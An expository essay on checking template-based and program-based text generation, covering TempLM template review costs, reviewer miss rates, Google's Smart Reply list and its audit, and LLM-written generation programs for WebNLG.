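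For restaurants, a small handwritten set comes close to both of the sets above. *E2E NLG Challenge* (Puzikov and Gurevych, 2018) describes a template system, TUDA, that took "just a few hours" to develop. Its BLEU score of 56.6 is less than two points below that of the set of 39,964. Reading TempLM's restaurant templates takes about as long as developing TUDA did, so in a domain with eight fields, extracting templates from a model may save no human time. The case for extraction is stronger for biographies, where volunteers needed almost three minutes per template and their work scored lower.

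### Hours of reading

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each template, the time in hours is the number of templates divided by 120. The last column is the number of templates multiplied by the average length of a description in the dataset.

| Template set | Templates | Time at 30 seconds each | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, full method | 80 | 40 minutes | 7,400 |
| Restaurants, full method | 472 | 4 hours | 9,300 |
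| Restaurants, without refinement or validation | 2,047 | 17 hours | 40,500 |
| Restaurants, from all human descriptions | 39,964 | 333 hours | 791,000 |

One person can read the second set in an afternoon. The third takes two long days, and its reader would find about 438 templates to correct instead of 25. The fourth takes more than eight weeks at 40 hours a week, and it would need another review whenever new training data changed the templates. Having a second person review each set would double the total hours of work.

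Going from 472 to 2,047 templates adds 13 hours of reading and raises the BLEU score by 2.5 points. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how many people will read the texts, since the review happens once and the gain applies to every listing.

The number of templates is a poor guide to review time when templates differ in length. The biography set has about a sixth as many templates as the restaurant set but nearly four-fifths as many words. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each template reads the restaurant set at a careful 40 words a minute but the biography set at 186, which is fast for someone checking every phrase against a list of fields. At 40 words a minute, the 80 biography templates take about three hours to review instead of 40 minutes.

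Yuan and colleagues found that SynthBio's editors spent 239 seconds on each draft. At that rate, reviewing 80 templates would take 5.3 hours. This estimate is probably too high, because the drafts, at 234 words, were longer than the templates, and the editors were rewriting as well as reading. Adjusting for length alone reduces it to about two hours.

Checking a template with different values also adds to the work. With seven values for price, six for customer rating and two for family-friendliness, a template with all three fields has 84 possible fillings, even if the name, food and area stay fixed. Seven well-chosen fillings are enough to show every value at least once. Showing every pair of values from different fields takes 42, which would catch a problem like "despite its cheap prices" before "family friendly". A reviewer can read seven fillings in thirty seconds, but hardly 42.

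Reviewers' attention is limited too. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their volunteers typically read only about 5 to 20 examples before they were mentally tired. Writing templates is harder than reading them, but reviewers are still unlikely to read with equal care for four hours, and they miss faults when they are tired.

A reviewer with little time can begin with the templates that the system will use most. Records in the restaurant test set have 6.91 fields on average and eight at most, so at least 64 per cent of them must have six or more. Only 29 combinations of fields are that long, so at most 145 templates cover all these records, and reading them takes about 73 minutes. The operator could leave the other clusters switched off until someone has read their templates, or give each cluster a single plain template.

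### Templates that combine

Much of a long template list consists of the same sentences in different combinations. For example, a restaurant template with a rating and one without may otherwise be identical. One of the volunteers avoided this repetition by writing templates for single sentences of a biography and then rearranging them into complete templates. Zhang and colleagues observed that this worked well, and they hope to extend TempLM to templates that can be combined.

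If each template is a single sentence, the list grows with the number of fields rather than the number of combinations. Five sentences for each of seven optional restaurant fields make 35 templates, while five whole texts for each of 120 combinations make 600. When a record has no rating, the program leaves out the sentence about it. One sentence per fact reads stiffly, and sentences that combine two or three facts make the list longer, but it stays far shorter than a list of whole texts.

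The difference is greater still for biographies. Suppose a program has five versions of a sentence on each of six topics (birth, education, career, parents, marriage and death). A reviewer has to read 30 sentences, or about 465 words if each six-sentence biography is as long as those in SynthBio. The program can combine these sentences into 5⁶, or 15,625, different biographies in a fixed order, or 11,250,000 if it can also change the order.

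Nobody will read all of the possible combinations, and approving each sentence separately doesn't make them all safe. For example, the biography of the invented Helmuth von Schneider says that his parents were Anna and Anton and that he died in Düren in 1999. Two acceptable templates could give "His father was Anton Schneider. He died in Düren in 1999." The second sentence is meant to be about Helmuth, but it appears to report his father's death. Similarly, "The couple had no children" makes no sense if the program has left out the sentence about the marriage.

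Using [name] instead of a pronoun in every sentence prevents the first mistake, but the text then repeats "Helmuth von Schneider" six times. Alternatively, a reviewer can read the sentences in pairs. If the order is fixed but any topic may be missing, the 30 sentences can form 375 neighbouring pairs, which take about three hours to review at 30 seconds each. This would reveal the confusion about the father, but would miss problems that only appear across three sentences, such as a pronoun that refers back past the previous sentence.

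Rules about which pieces can be joined reduce the number of combinations to review. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022) describes TacoBot, which guides people through tasks step by step. TacoBot stores phrases and sentences and joins them by handwritten rules, which its designers sorted by the stage of the conversation. A reviewer therefore doesn't need to check a greeting next to an instruction if the two belong to different stages, but does need to read the rules. TacoBot also cuts retrieved texts into short pieces and inserts them among its own phrases, so no list of templates covers everything a user hears.

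Another way to shorten the list is to write templates general enough for several subjects. *SynthDST* uses one group of templates for each of 22 dialogue acts, such as a request or a confirmation, and fills in the subject area along with the values. Each act has two to four templates, for a total of between 44 and 88, compared with more than 200 for the earlier method. A language model then rewrites the dialogue, so the list doesn't contain the final wording either.

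General wording can also fit badly. Kasner and Dušek had only one template for each kind of fact, so they sometimes had to choose the broadest version. Their template for a country is "X is from Y", even though "X is a food from Y" would be better for a dish. Their template for nationality has the same form, and it produces "is from United States", without the article, and "is from French people" when the nationality in the data is "French people". More templates would fix such sentences, and so would a model that rewrites them afterwards.

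Some systems restrict what the rewriting model can do. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Iterative Text Editing* (2020), a program starts with one template per fact and a model merges the sentences step by step. The model can only keep each word, delete it or insert a phrase before it, and the phrases come from a fixed vocabulary. A reviewer who read that vocabulary and the templates would know every word the system can add. Deletions would still be a risk, because removing "not" from "Aromi is not family friendly" reverses its meaning.

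## What people can check when they validate and sanitise

A person can read TempLM's restaurant templates in about an afternoon, but this only helps if they know what to look for and somebody acts on what they find. The method also includes an automatic check, which is easy to confuse with a human one because Zhang and colleagues call both "validation". The table shows how each activity applies to the template "[name] serves delicious [food] food".

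| Activity | Who does it | Effect on the template |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic validation | A program that uses BART's probabilities | Keeps it if the filled sentence is probable enough for most restaurants |
| Human inspection | A person with a list of the fields | Reveals that no field supplies the word "delicious" |
| Sanitising | A person who edits the set | Removes the word or the whole template |

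Automatic validation is good at removing templates that suit few records, but it can keep a common embellishment. People can spot an embellishment such as "delicious" at once, but they can't tell by reading two clean templates which suits more restaurants.

Zhang and colleagues propose that an inspector sanitise all the templates before anyone uses the system, and they conclude that this gives a "strict guarantee" of faithfulness. They report no experiment in which people inspected the set, so their results don't show how many faults an inspector would find, how long the work would take, or how well the corrected set would perform. The guarantee depends on how well the inspectors clean the set.

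The phrase-matching program identified the known faulty templates, 5.2 per cent of the total, so an operator could find those 25 or so without reading any templates. However, the phrase lists that Zhang and colleagues print are short. For a rating of 3 out of 5, they include "three star" and "average customer rating" but not "so-so". Operators need to read templates mainly to find faults that no list anticipates, and there is no count of those.

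### A procedure for reviewing a set

A reviewer needs the definition of each field, its possible values, and a sample of real values for open fields such as names.

1. Have a program flag every fixed word that matches a value in the database. Not every match is a fault, since "high" is harmless in "on the high street".
2. Read each template and ask which field supports each claim. This catches additions such as "delicious", or "next door" for a landmark that is merely nearby.
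3. Read it again for tone. "[name] is a cheap place to dump the kids" might be faithful for every cheap, family-friendly restaurant, but few owners would want it on their page.
4. Fill the template with awkward values and read the results.
5. Correct or delete each faulty template.
6. Run the selector again for every cluster that has changed, and check that each record still gets a suitable text.
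7. Log each decision, and repeat the relevant steps when the templates, fields, values or selector change.

Ordinary values hide many problems of fit, so the values in step 4 should be extreme ones:

| Template | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "[name] is near the [near]." | the Crown Plaza Hotel | "Aromi is near the the Crown Plaza Hotel." |
| "[name] is in the [area]." | Times Square | "Aromi is in the Times Square." |
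| "[name] is near [near]." | Another branch of the same chain | "Starbucks is near Starbucks." |
| "Born to [mother] and [father]," | No mother in the record | "Born to and Anton Schneider," |

TempLM made no errors on the 54 records with unfamiliar names, which included Times Square as an area. That test counted unfaithful texts, so a stray "the" would not have affected the result. Other values worth trying are the longest name in the database, a name that ends in a question mark, and a name that is also an ordinary word.

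The log should give the exact wording of the template, the reviewer, the date, the values tried, the decision and the reason for it. If a customer later complains about a sentence, the operator can look up who approved its template and whether they tried a value like the one that caused the complaint. Recording the reasons also saves work, because once someone has rejected "next door", a program can search for the phrase in every later set.

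How much new review is needed depends on what changed. Retraining the model may produce new templates, which somebody has to read, but a template can keep its approval if its wording is identical and its fields still mean the same thing. If a price band is added, the reviewer has to check the templates that mention price with the new band filled in. A new selector doesn't change the wording, so the reviewer can check which templates it now uses without rereading them.

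### Deleting a template or correcting it

Deleting a template is the quickest way to deal with a fault, but it reduces coverage, the share of records for which the system has a suitable template. If a reviewer deletes every template in a cluster, restaurants with that combination of fields get no description.

Deleting 25 restaurant templates would do little harm if the faults were spread evenly, because most of the affected clusters would still have three or four templates. But the faults may be concentrated in a few clusters, because the templates in a cluster come from one model describing similar records, and the same bad phrase can occur in all five. In the worst case, 25 deletions would empty five full clusters.

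An operator can fill such a gap with a template from another cluster. For example, "[name] is a [food] restaurant" works for any restaurant whose record has a name and a food. The text remains faithful to the record, but it omits the price, the rating and whatever else the record contains.

Biographies have less slack. Take the earlier invented example, in which every template needs six optional facts, each fact is present for 80 per cent of people, and the templates all need different facts. The share of people without a suitable template rises quickly as a reviewer deletes templates:

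| Templates left for an occupation | People for whom none fits |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 8 | 9% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 4 | 30% |

Correcting a template avoids this loss, but the correction also needs a review. Suppose a reviewer replaces "so-so" with [rating]. The selector may have used the old template only for middling restaurants, but it can use the new one for any restaurant, so a fault elsewhere in the sentence would affect many more listings. If the correction instead uses wording to which BART assigns a low probability, the selector may hardly ever use it, and the cluster will have less variety than its number of templates suggests.

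The operator can see both effects by running the selector on the same records before and after the changes and comparing how many records have no template, how many facts the texts omit, and how often the selector uses each template.

### How many faults remain

Reviewers miss things. Let K be the number of templates, q the share that are faulty, m the share of faults that one reviewer misses, and r the number of reviewers. If the reviewers miss faults independently of one another, and somebody fixes every fault that at least one of them finds, the expected number left is

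> K · q · mʳ.

TempLM's restaurant set has K = 472 and q = 5.2 per cent, which gives about 24.5 faulty templates before review. Zhang and colleagues did not measure a miss rate, so the values of m below are assumptions.

| Miss rate m | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

With 25 faults and a miss rate of 10 per cent, one reviewer leaves about 2.5 faults on average and two leave about 0.25. Each fault has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both reviewers, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. Two fairly careful reviewers would therefore fail to meet a strict guarantee of no faults in about one review in five.

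The formula also shows how much automatic filtering and repair help reviewers. Without those steps, the restaurant set has about 438 faulty templates, and two reviewers would leave 4.4 of them after about 34 hours of reading in total. One reviewer working on the filtered and repaired set leaves 2.5 after four hours.

The weak point of the model is its assumption that reviewers miss faults independently, when some faults are much harder for everyone to notice than others. If the reviewers' instructions don't define [near], everyone may accept "next door", however many reviewers there are. Suppose nobody notices 6 per cent of the faults, and each reviewer misses about 4.3 per cent of the others. A single reviewer still misses 10 per cent overall and leaves 2.5 faults. But two reviewers now leave 1.5 instead of 0.25, and adding more barely lowers the number.

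The share of faults that two reviewers both miss is the average of the squared miss rate across faults. This equals m², where m is the average miss rate, plus the variance of the miss rate. Using m² alone therefore underestimates the share that both miss whenever the reviewers find the same faults difficult.

Anyone can miss a mistake while thinking about something else. For example, the instructions for volunteer template writers contain "a Andorran writer", without comment, a few paragraphs after explaining the [article] field, which is meant to prevent this error.

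Reviewers with different jobs should be less likely to miss the same problems. One can compare the templates with the field definitions, another can read only filled texts, as a customer would, and a third can look for values that break the sentences. They should finish before discussing the set, since a reviewer who has heard that a cluster is fine will probably read it less carefully.

An operator can estimate the miss rate by planting faults. If a colleague hides 20 faulty templates in the set and the reviewer overlooks two, the estimate is 10 per cent. With so few planted faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent, so the expected number of real faults left could be from 0.3 to 8. The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who catches every misplaced "Chinese" may still miss "next door". Somebody has to remove the planted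 templates after the review.

Comparing two reviewers' lists gives another estimate. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 15 of the other's 18. If that rate holds for all faults, the total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. The two lists together contain 23 different faults, so about one is left. This calculation also assumes independence, and it leaves out any faults that neither reviewer can see.

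### Volunteers who wrote templates

In the TempLM paper's only experiment with people, ten volunteers from a computer science department wrote templates. Each had thirty minutes to write at least ten, and they averaged eleven.

The volunteers could click through roughly 200 records with their biographies, the same material TempLM used, on one side of the screen. They wrote templates on the other side, in an editor that turned valid field names orange. Zhang and colleagues then gave the finished templates to TempLM's selector and compared the resulting biographies with the reference texts.

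| Templates | Writers, BERTScore | Writers, BLEU | Spies, BERTScore | Spies, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One volunteer, on average | 51.3 | 37.3 | 42.2 | 24.9 |
| Five volunteers pooled | 54.0 | 39.1 | 48.5 | 32.1 |
| TempLM | 58.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 34.4 |

Most volunteers looked through some of the examples, picked one that seemed typical, and replaced its values with fields. They usually tired after 5 to 20 examples, so some wrote no template that suited the less common biographies. Others picked an example that turned out to be unusual. TempLM avoids this problem because a program can score a candidate template on every record in the cluster.

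The study is reasonable evidence that half an hour isn't enough for an untrained person to write templates that match a collection of 200 biographies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trained writers who knew the subject might have done better, and the scores favour TempLM's wording in any case.

The experiment tested how well people write templates, not how well they check them. Nobody showed the volunteers a template from TempLM or asked them to find a fault in one, and neither score counts false statements. The tasks also require different knowledge. Writing a good template requires knowing what is typical of 200 people, which is why reading only 20 examples did so much harm. But someone can see that "South Korea" doesn't belong in a template from just the template and the list of fields. An experiment on checking would give volunteers a set of templates with known faults and count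 how many faults they missed.

### Smart Reply, a reviewed list in daily use

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in Inbox, a Google email app, that suggests three short answers to an incoming email, such as "Sure, I'll be there." The user can send one with a tap. At the time, the system helped to write 10 per cent of all replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox. As in TempLM, a neural network picks from a closed list that people have checked. The entries are complete replies without fields, so no inserted value can make them ungrammatical.

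The launch post, Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), explains that the engineers didn't write rules by hand because emails are too varied for anyone to think of enough rules. But an early prototype that wrote freely suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything, because the phrase is common in email. Lowering the scores of replies that suit every message fixed this, but it didn't deal with replies that were likely but unsuitable. Kannan and colleagues give the examples "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone".

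They built the list of permitted replies from sentences that many users had written, in several steps:

1. A program collected a few million of the most frequent sentences, after removing personal details, and simplified each one by dropping words that add little.
2. People defined about 100 clusters by purpose, such as thanking someone, and gave each cluster three to five examples.
3. The program linked sentences that share short sequences of words. "Thank you for updating" shares "thank you" with an example in the thanks cluster.
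4. Labels then spread along the links. The program looked for labels that agreed with the examples and differed as little as possible between linked sentences, and it dropped labels with low scores.
5. To find purposes that nobody had thought of, it drew 100 unlabelled sentences at random, treated each as a possible new cluster, and spread the labels again. It repeated this until no new clusters appeared, which produced up to five times as many as people had defined.
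6. Human raters checked the highest-scoring sentences in each cluster.

The question in the last step matters most for auditability. A rater saw a sentence, the name of a cluster and a few examples, and had to say whether the sentence belonged there. "Thanks hon!" belongs with "Thanks!" and "Thank you", so a rater who answered correctly would have approved it. *EnronSR* (Shay, Davidson and Grinberg, 2024) describes a stricter process, citing Kannan and colleagues, in which annotators selected a safe reply for each cluster. Google may well have done more than its engineers wrote down. But the published question covers meaning and not tone, and a reviewer can be expected to find only the faults that the instructions mention.

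To confine the network to the list, the program stores the replies in a trie, a tree in which replies with the same opening share a branch. Suppose the list is "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Yes, I can be there". After "Yes, I", the only permitted next word is "can", and after that the reply must either end or continue with "be". The program runs a beam search and discards any continuation not in the trie, so the network can't produce an unlisted sentence, however probable it is.

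The amount of computation this search needs depends on the length of the replies and the number of candidates kept at each step, not on the size of the list. When the program kept 16 candidates, it found the same best reply as comparing the whole list did in 93 per cent of cases. TempLM's selector, by contrast, fills and scores every template in a cluster.

The length of the list still matters when people check it. Smart Reply suggested about 12,900 different replies in a day, so its full list had at least that many. If one in a hundred of those replies were unsuitable and the raters missed a tenth of the unsuitable ones, about 13 would reach users.

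### The price of leaving out rare replies

Even a list of this size misses much of what people write. In a sample of 10 million replies of at most ten words or punctuation marks, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent occurred only once, which means a list of frequent sentences can't include them. Many rare replies are probably unusual ways of saying something common, so the list covers meanings better than wordings, but it loses specific details.

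Shay and colleagues compared Smart Reply's suggestions with real replies. In May 2022, they created 150 Gmail accounts, sent them old emails between employees of the energy company Enron, and recorded the suggestions. Smart Reply offered none for about 64 per cent of the emails that the employees had answered. Its suggestions averaged 3.2 words, compared with 10.1 words for the first sentence alone of the human replies.

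These gaps come only partly from the list. A separate network controls whether any replies are offered, and its designers meant it to offer none when a message is sensitive or contains an open question. The Enron emails were also about twenty years old, but two of the researchers checked a sample of the replies and found outdated language in no more than 7 per cent.

Shay and colleagues also classified 81 per cent of the suggestions as positive, and people's own replies were negative twice as often. One employee had answered an email with "I do not want my name in the article". Smart Reply's suggestions for that email were "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me." No reviewer would object to these replies when reading them on a list, because whether they are right depends on the message and on what the user wants to say. Approving a restaurant template gives more assurance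 that the output will be right, since the facts come from the record.

A labelled list does let developers add rules to the network's choices. Smart Reply never offers two replies from the same cluster. If its top suggestions include a clear yes but no refusal, it searches the negative replies separately and puts one in third place. When Google switched off the rules for variety, users chose suggestions about 7.5 per cent less often. TempLM could use similar rules, for example by grouping near-identical templates and keeping only one from each group. But the audit's figure of 81 per cent shows that such rules did not remove the bias towards agreement.

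For comparison, Shay and colleagues had GPT-3, an older model that writes freely, answer the same emails. Its first sentences averaged 9.5 words. Its replies were somewhat closer in meaning to the human ones than Smart Reply's were, scoring 0.31 against 0.25 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, though neither came very close. Shay and colleagues point out that nothing limited what GPT-3 might write.

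### What Gmail uses now

Google has since moved towards freely generated replies. In 2024, it introduced longer suggestions from Gemini, its large language model, to improve on the old one-liners, according to Engadget's *Google launches Gemini's contextual smart replies in Gmail*. In 2025, it announced replies that imitate the user's tone by drawing on past emails and stored files.

The current feature is Suggested Replies, which Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* calls an update to Smart Replies. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie, and Gemini drafts an answer in the user's style. Nobody could have read that answer beforehand, because it depends on the conversation and on how the user writes.

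MacRumors' *Gmail Users Can Now Use These Three AI Features Without Paying* (2026) reported that Suggested Replies became free for personal accounts in the United States in January 2026. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists it as available only in English, for those accounts and for paying customers worldwide. In November, Google (2026) extended email summaries and a drafting tool to all adult users of its work and school accounts, but not Suggested Replies. Google doesn't say in these announcements whether people without the feature still get replies from a fixed list.

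Raters used to approve a reply once for everybody, but now the user checks each draft before sending it. On its help page, Google warns that Gemini may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information, and users can edit the draft. Relying on the sender is reasonable for email, because the sender knows the relevant facts, such as whether an aunt should bring cake. A person reading a restaurant listing doesn't know whether it is accurate, and by then the text is already public.

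## Programs, placeholders and later checks in place of a template list

An operator can control a text before publishing it by reviewing a list of templates. The operator can also have a language model write an ordinary program that produces the text, have the model write the text with placeholders for values it never receives, or let it write freely and check the results.

### Facts that link to one another

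The main experiments with model-written programs use WebNLG, the dataset of encyclopaedic facts that Kasner and Dušek also used. Its records consist of triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Warczyński and colleagues give the example of (Mozart, birthplace, Vienna) and (Mozart, birth year, 1756), which can become "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna." This sentence is faithful to the triples, but Mozart was actually born in Salzburg.

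Unlike the facts in a restaurant record, WebNLG facts can form a chain. If a third triple gives Vienna as the capital of Austria, the text has to describe Vienna as well as Mozart. Predicates correspond to the fields in the restaurant data, but there are many more of them. Kasner and Dušek wrote templates for 354 predicates, which can form 62,481 pairs and more than seven million groups of three, though most of these combinations never occur in a record.

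### A rule for each combination of facts

Warczyński and colleagues had Llama 3 write a separate rule for each combination of predicates. Each rule is a short piece of Python, usually a template with a little code around it, for instance to turn a month's number into its name.

The selector is also ordinary code. It looks for a rule whose predicates match those in the record. If there is none, it uses the rule that covers the most facts and repeats the search for the rest. As a last resort, it prints the triple unchanged, such as "Mozart birthplace Vienna". A reader can work out in advance which rules will be applied to a record, unlike in TempLM, where a neural network chooses the template.

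Llama 3 wrote each rule from a set of facts and a human description of them, with an instruction that the code should also work for other names and values. A program then ran the code and compared its output with the description. It accepted the rule if at most five character insertions, deletions or replacements would turn one into the other. Otherwise the model received the faulty output and tried again. This produced 3,408 rules in just under seven hours.

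Warczyński and colleagues then added rules for combinations that were missing from the training data. They grouped predicates that tend to occur together into clusters and took every combination of two, three or four predicates within each cluster. A cluster of 20 predicates has 6,175 such combinations. For each one, Llama 3 made up a record and a description, then wrote a rule to reproduce the description. This added about 110,000 rules.

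The median rule has five lines, so a programmer can read one quickly. But at 30 seconds each, reading all 113,000 would take about 940 hours, or nearly 24 working weeks. Reading the first 3,408 would take about 28 hours. An operator who used only those would lose little on familiar subjects, because the remaining rules raised BLEU by just 0.3 per cent on the test records, which covered the same subjects as the training data. The remaining rules may help more with new combinations of facts.

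The rules need reading, as two of the examples that Warczyński and colleagues print show. One, for a person's birth, education and award, ends "He won the prestigious [award]", which calls every winner a man and every award prestigious. The other was written for a company that makes web applications:

> "[subject] not only offers applications in the [industry] industry, but also produces [product] services."

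For a brewery, this would give "not only offers applications in the brewing industry, but also produces beer services".

The acceptance test makes such faults more likely. It runs a rule only on the example the rule came from, whereas TempLM also scores a template on other records. If the human description contained the word "prestigious", a rule that omitted the word would even have failed the test, because the word is longer than five characters.

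In Warczyński and colleagues' blind test on 75 records, the experts who rated fluency also found major hallucinations in 13 per cent of the texts from these rules, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3 writing freely and 33 per cent for BART. Nobody had reviewed the rules beforehand, so the result shows that readable rules can still produce unfaithful text. The researchers suspect that some of the errors came from the made-up descriptions and others from the code. Once the faults were known, an experienced programmer fixed five of them in an average of three minutes each.

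### Sixteen programs instead of 113,000 rules

Lango and Dušek got rid of the long list by having language models write one program for each of WebNLG's 16 subject areas. A program can treat a birthplace in the same way whatever other facts accompany it, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every combination. The models worked from the facts alone, without human descriptions. They had five roles, which Lango and Dušek call agents:

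1. The test engineer writes example records with suitable descriptions, 50 at a time, until at least three of them cover each predicate.
2. The software architect decides which functions the program needs and what each should do.
3. The software engineer writes these functions one by one.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the examples and asks a language model whether each text includes every fact and adds nothing. It stops after five failures.
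5. The code analyst works out whether the failures come from particular functions or from the whole design. The work then goes back to the engineer or the architect.

The cycle ends when the program passes every test or reaches the limit of ten rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the open models. Lango and Dušek ran the process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. The program then runs without a language model. It described the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card.

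A typical program groups the facts by subject, attaches some of them to the subject's name, builds a clause from the others and then smooths the sentence. The 16 programs average 168 lines each, or about 2,700 lines in total.

The six specialists who compared Llama 3.3 with BART also judged the texts that GPT-4.1's programs produced from the same 100 records. Minor hallucinations are errors such as a misspelt name, and major ones are facts that the record doesn't support.

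| Problem | GPT-4.1's programs | Llama 3.3 70B | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Minor hallucinations | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Omissions | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Clumsy or ungrammatical language | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| Repetitions | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The programs' advantage over Llama in major hallucinations could also be due to chance. If both systems were equally prone to them, one system would produce all five about 6 per cent of the time. The minor errors make chance a less likely explanation, since Llama made seven and the programs made none.

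The programs therefore seem at least as faithful as Llama, with no measurable loss of fluency or completeness. Lango and Dušek still warn that the programs may produce false statements and need thorough testing before use.

### The gap in the grammar scores

A second comparison is much less favourable to the programs. Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 to judge whether each text was grammatical, on WebNLG and on three other test sets from the GEM 2024 competition. The table gives the percentage of texts judged grammatical.

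| Test records | GPT-4.1's programs | Llama 3.3 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 73.4 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| GEM, real facts | 73.0 | 98.4 | 68.9 |
| GEM, invented names | 73.8 | 93.7 | 61.9 |
| GEM, swapped names | 51.7 | 81.8 | 42.6 |

On WebNLG, the 1.8-point gap between the programs and Llama fits the specialists' finding that the two were about equally fluent. On GEM's real facts, the gap is 25.4 points, mostly because Llama's own texts scored 23 points higher there than on WebNLG. No other system's score changed much between the two sets of real facts, whether it was the programs, BART or the programs that three other models had written.

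Llama was scoring its own output, and it may have given higher scores to text in a style like its own. That could explain part of its lead, but not why the lead is so much larger on one set than on the other. People rated only the WebNLG texts, so it is uncertain how much worse the programs' grammar is on the GEM sets.

Dates in the GEM data have a different format, which caused some programs to fail with an error. Lango and Dušek report that this lowered the results.

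Llama 3.3 also served as the evaluator while the agents were writing the programs, so a mistake it tends to overlook could survive both the tests and the final scoring. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, warns against this kind of arrangement because a model that judges its own answers tends to miss its own errors. The specialists' ratings are therefore better evidence, even though they cover only 100 records.

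The quality of a program also depends on the model that wrote it. Programs written by Llama 3.3 scored 63.5 for grammar on WebNLG, ten points below those written by GPT-4.1. Newer models may well write even better programs.

### Tracing a word and finding a fault

To test whether people can understand the code, Lango and Dušek recruited two professional Python programmers, one with two years of experience and one with more than ten. After getting to know the code, which GPT-4.1 had written, the programmers received 25 records and the texts produced from them. Each text had one randomly chosen word highlighted, and the programmers had to name the line of code that produced it. The researchers checked each answer by deleting that line and seeing whether the word disappeared. Both programmers passed every test, taking an average of 9.6 seconds per word.

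In a second task, the programmers had to repair the code behind the texts in which the specialists had found omissions. They succeeded every time without an AI assistant, mostly within five minutes. They called the code fully understandable, though it contained some unused parts.

This is good evidence that people can establish afterwards why a system wrote something, which is the second half of auditability, but much weaker evidence that they can establish in advance what a program may write. A programmer tracing a word has the record, the text and the exact place in it that needs explaining, and has to follow only one route through the code. Someone checking the program in advance doesn't know which record will cause trouble or which words will be wrong.

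Suppose a program has these three lines of logic:

- Start with the year of birth: "Chopin was born in 1810".
- Add the occupation: "and worked as a composer".
- Add the birthplace. If the text already contains the word "born", write only "in Poland" to avoid repeating it.

If a record has only Chopin's birth year and birthplace, the program produces "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland". If it also has his occupation, the program produces "Chopin was born in 1810 and worked as a composer in Poland", although the record doesn't include where he worked. Each line of code looks sensible by itself. Someone who sees the false sentence can find the line responsible in seconds, but someone who reads only the code has to think of a record with all three facts to notice the problem.

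Approving 168 lines of code can be harder than approving 168 lines of templates because the number of possible routes through a program grows quickly as conditions are added. A program with 15 independent yes-or-no conditions has 32,768 possible routes, even if it fits on three pages. A template has only one, and the reader sees the whole sentence in order.

An operator can recover some of what a template list offers, for instance by extracting all the fixed text from the program and reading it as a list. This would expose a word like "prestigious" immediately, but not the sentence about Chopin's work. The list may also be incomplete, because some of the programs use libraries that add their own words, such as spelled-out numbers.

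Another method is to run the program on every possible combination of fields, with field names in place of the values, to produce a set of templates. Restaurant records have at most 120 combinations, so a reviewer could read one text for each in about an hour. The method works only if the program's wording depends on which fields are present and not on their values. If the code treats "cheap" differently from "high", the reviewer needs more examples. WebNLG has too many combinations to read them all, so the operator would have to choose a sample.

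Readable code could also replace a neural selector. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) give a coding model a sample of labelled examples and repeatedly ask it for the next rule of a classifier. They report that the resulting rule sets are competitive with those from leading rule-learning methods, and often better. A log of the template TempLM's selector chose for each record could serve as the labelled examples. If the rules reproduced most of the selector's choices, a reviewer could read them to see whether the system tends to omit poor ratings.

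### A model that picks passages or writes around a gap

Programs and template lists both fix the wording before a reader asks a question. This is harder for a university's admissions service, because applicants ask about the same rules in many different ways. For such cases, Handschuh and colleagues describe a pattern called "Model Selects, Rules Write", in which a language model handles each question but the important content comes unchanged from a source or database.

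In their example, an applicant asks which documents a master's programme in business innovation requires. A program has split the regulations into numbered passages:

| Number | Content of the passage |
|---|---|
| a1 | Entry requires a recognised bachelor's degree |
| a2 | Candidates must show that their English is at level C1 |
| a3 | Teaching begins in autumn |

The model receives the question and the passages but may return only passage numbers, ideally a1 and a2 in this case. Rules then print those passages word for word and reject any number that isn't on the list, so the model can't invent a requirement or weaken one by paraphrasing it.

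The method can still choose the wrong passages. Handschuh and colleagues call this a fault of relevance, not truth, and note that the applicant at least sees the source's own words. But an answer containing only a1 would be accurate and still harmful, because the applicant might not send an English certificate. As with templates, exact wording does not prevent omissions. The method also can't combine or summarise passages.

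For single values, such as an application fee of 250 Swiss francs, the pattern uses a placeholder. The model receives the topic of the sentence, the application fee, but not the amount. It returns the words before and after the amount. A rule rejects them if they contain a digit, and otherwise puts the amount between them.

This guarantees that the figure is correct, but not the rest of the sentence. "The application fee is CHF 250" and "The university refunds the application fee of CHF 250" would both pass, and so would a phrase that gives the amount in words as "two hundred francs". In effect, the model writes a new template for each request, and the applicant is the first person to read it.

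The system that Handschuh and colleagues use could allow such a review. It stores every answer from the model and reuses it for identical requests, so that people can repeat a run. The request for the fee sentence doesn't contain the amount, so one stored answer could serve for any fee. If someone read and approved that answer before the system used it, the answer would be a reviewed template.

Handschuh and colleagues did not measure this pattern themselves. They ran their example only with recorded answers, and the figures they quote come from entries in an October 2026 hackathon. They did not rerun those entries. In one of them, a program generated civil-protection alerts with the official hazard term locked.

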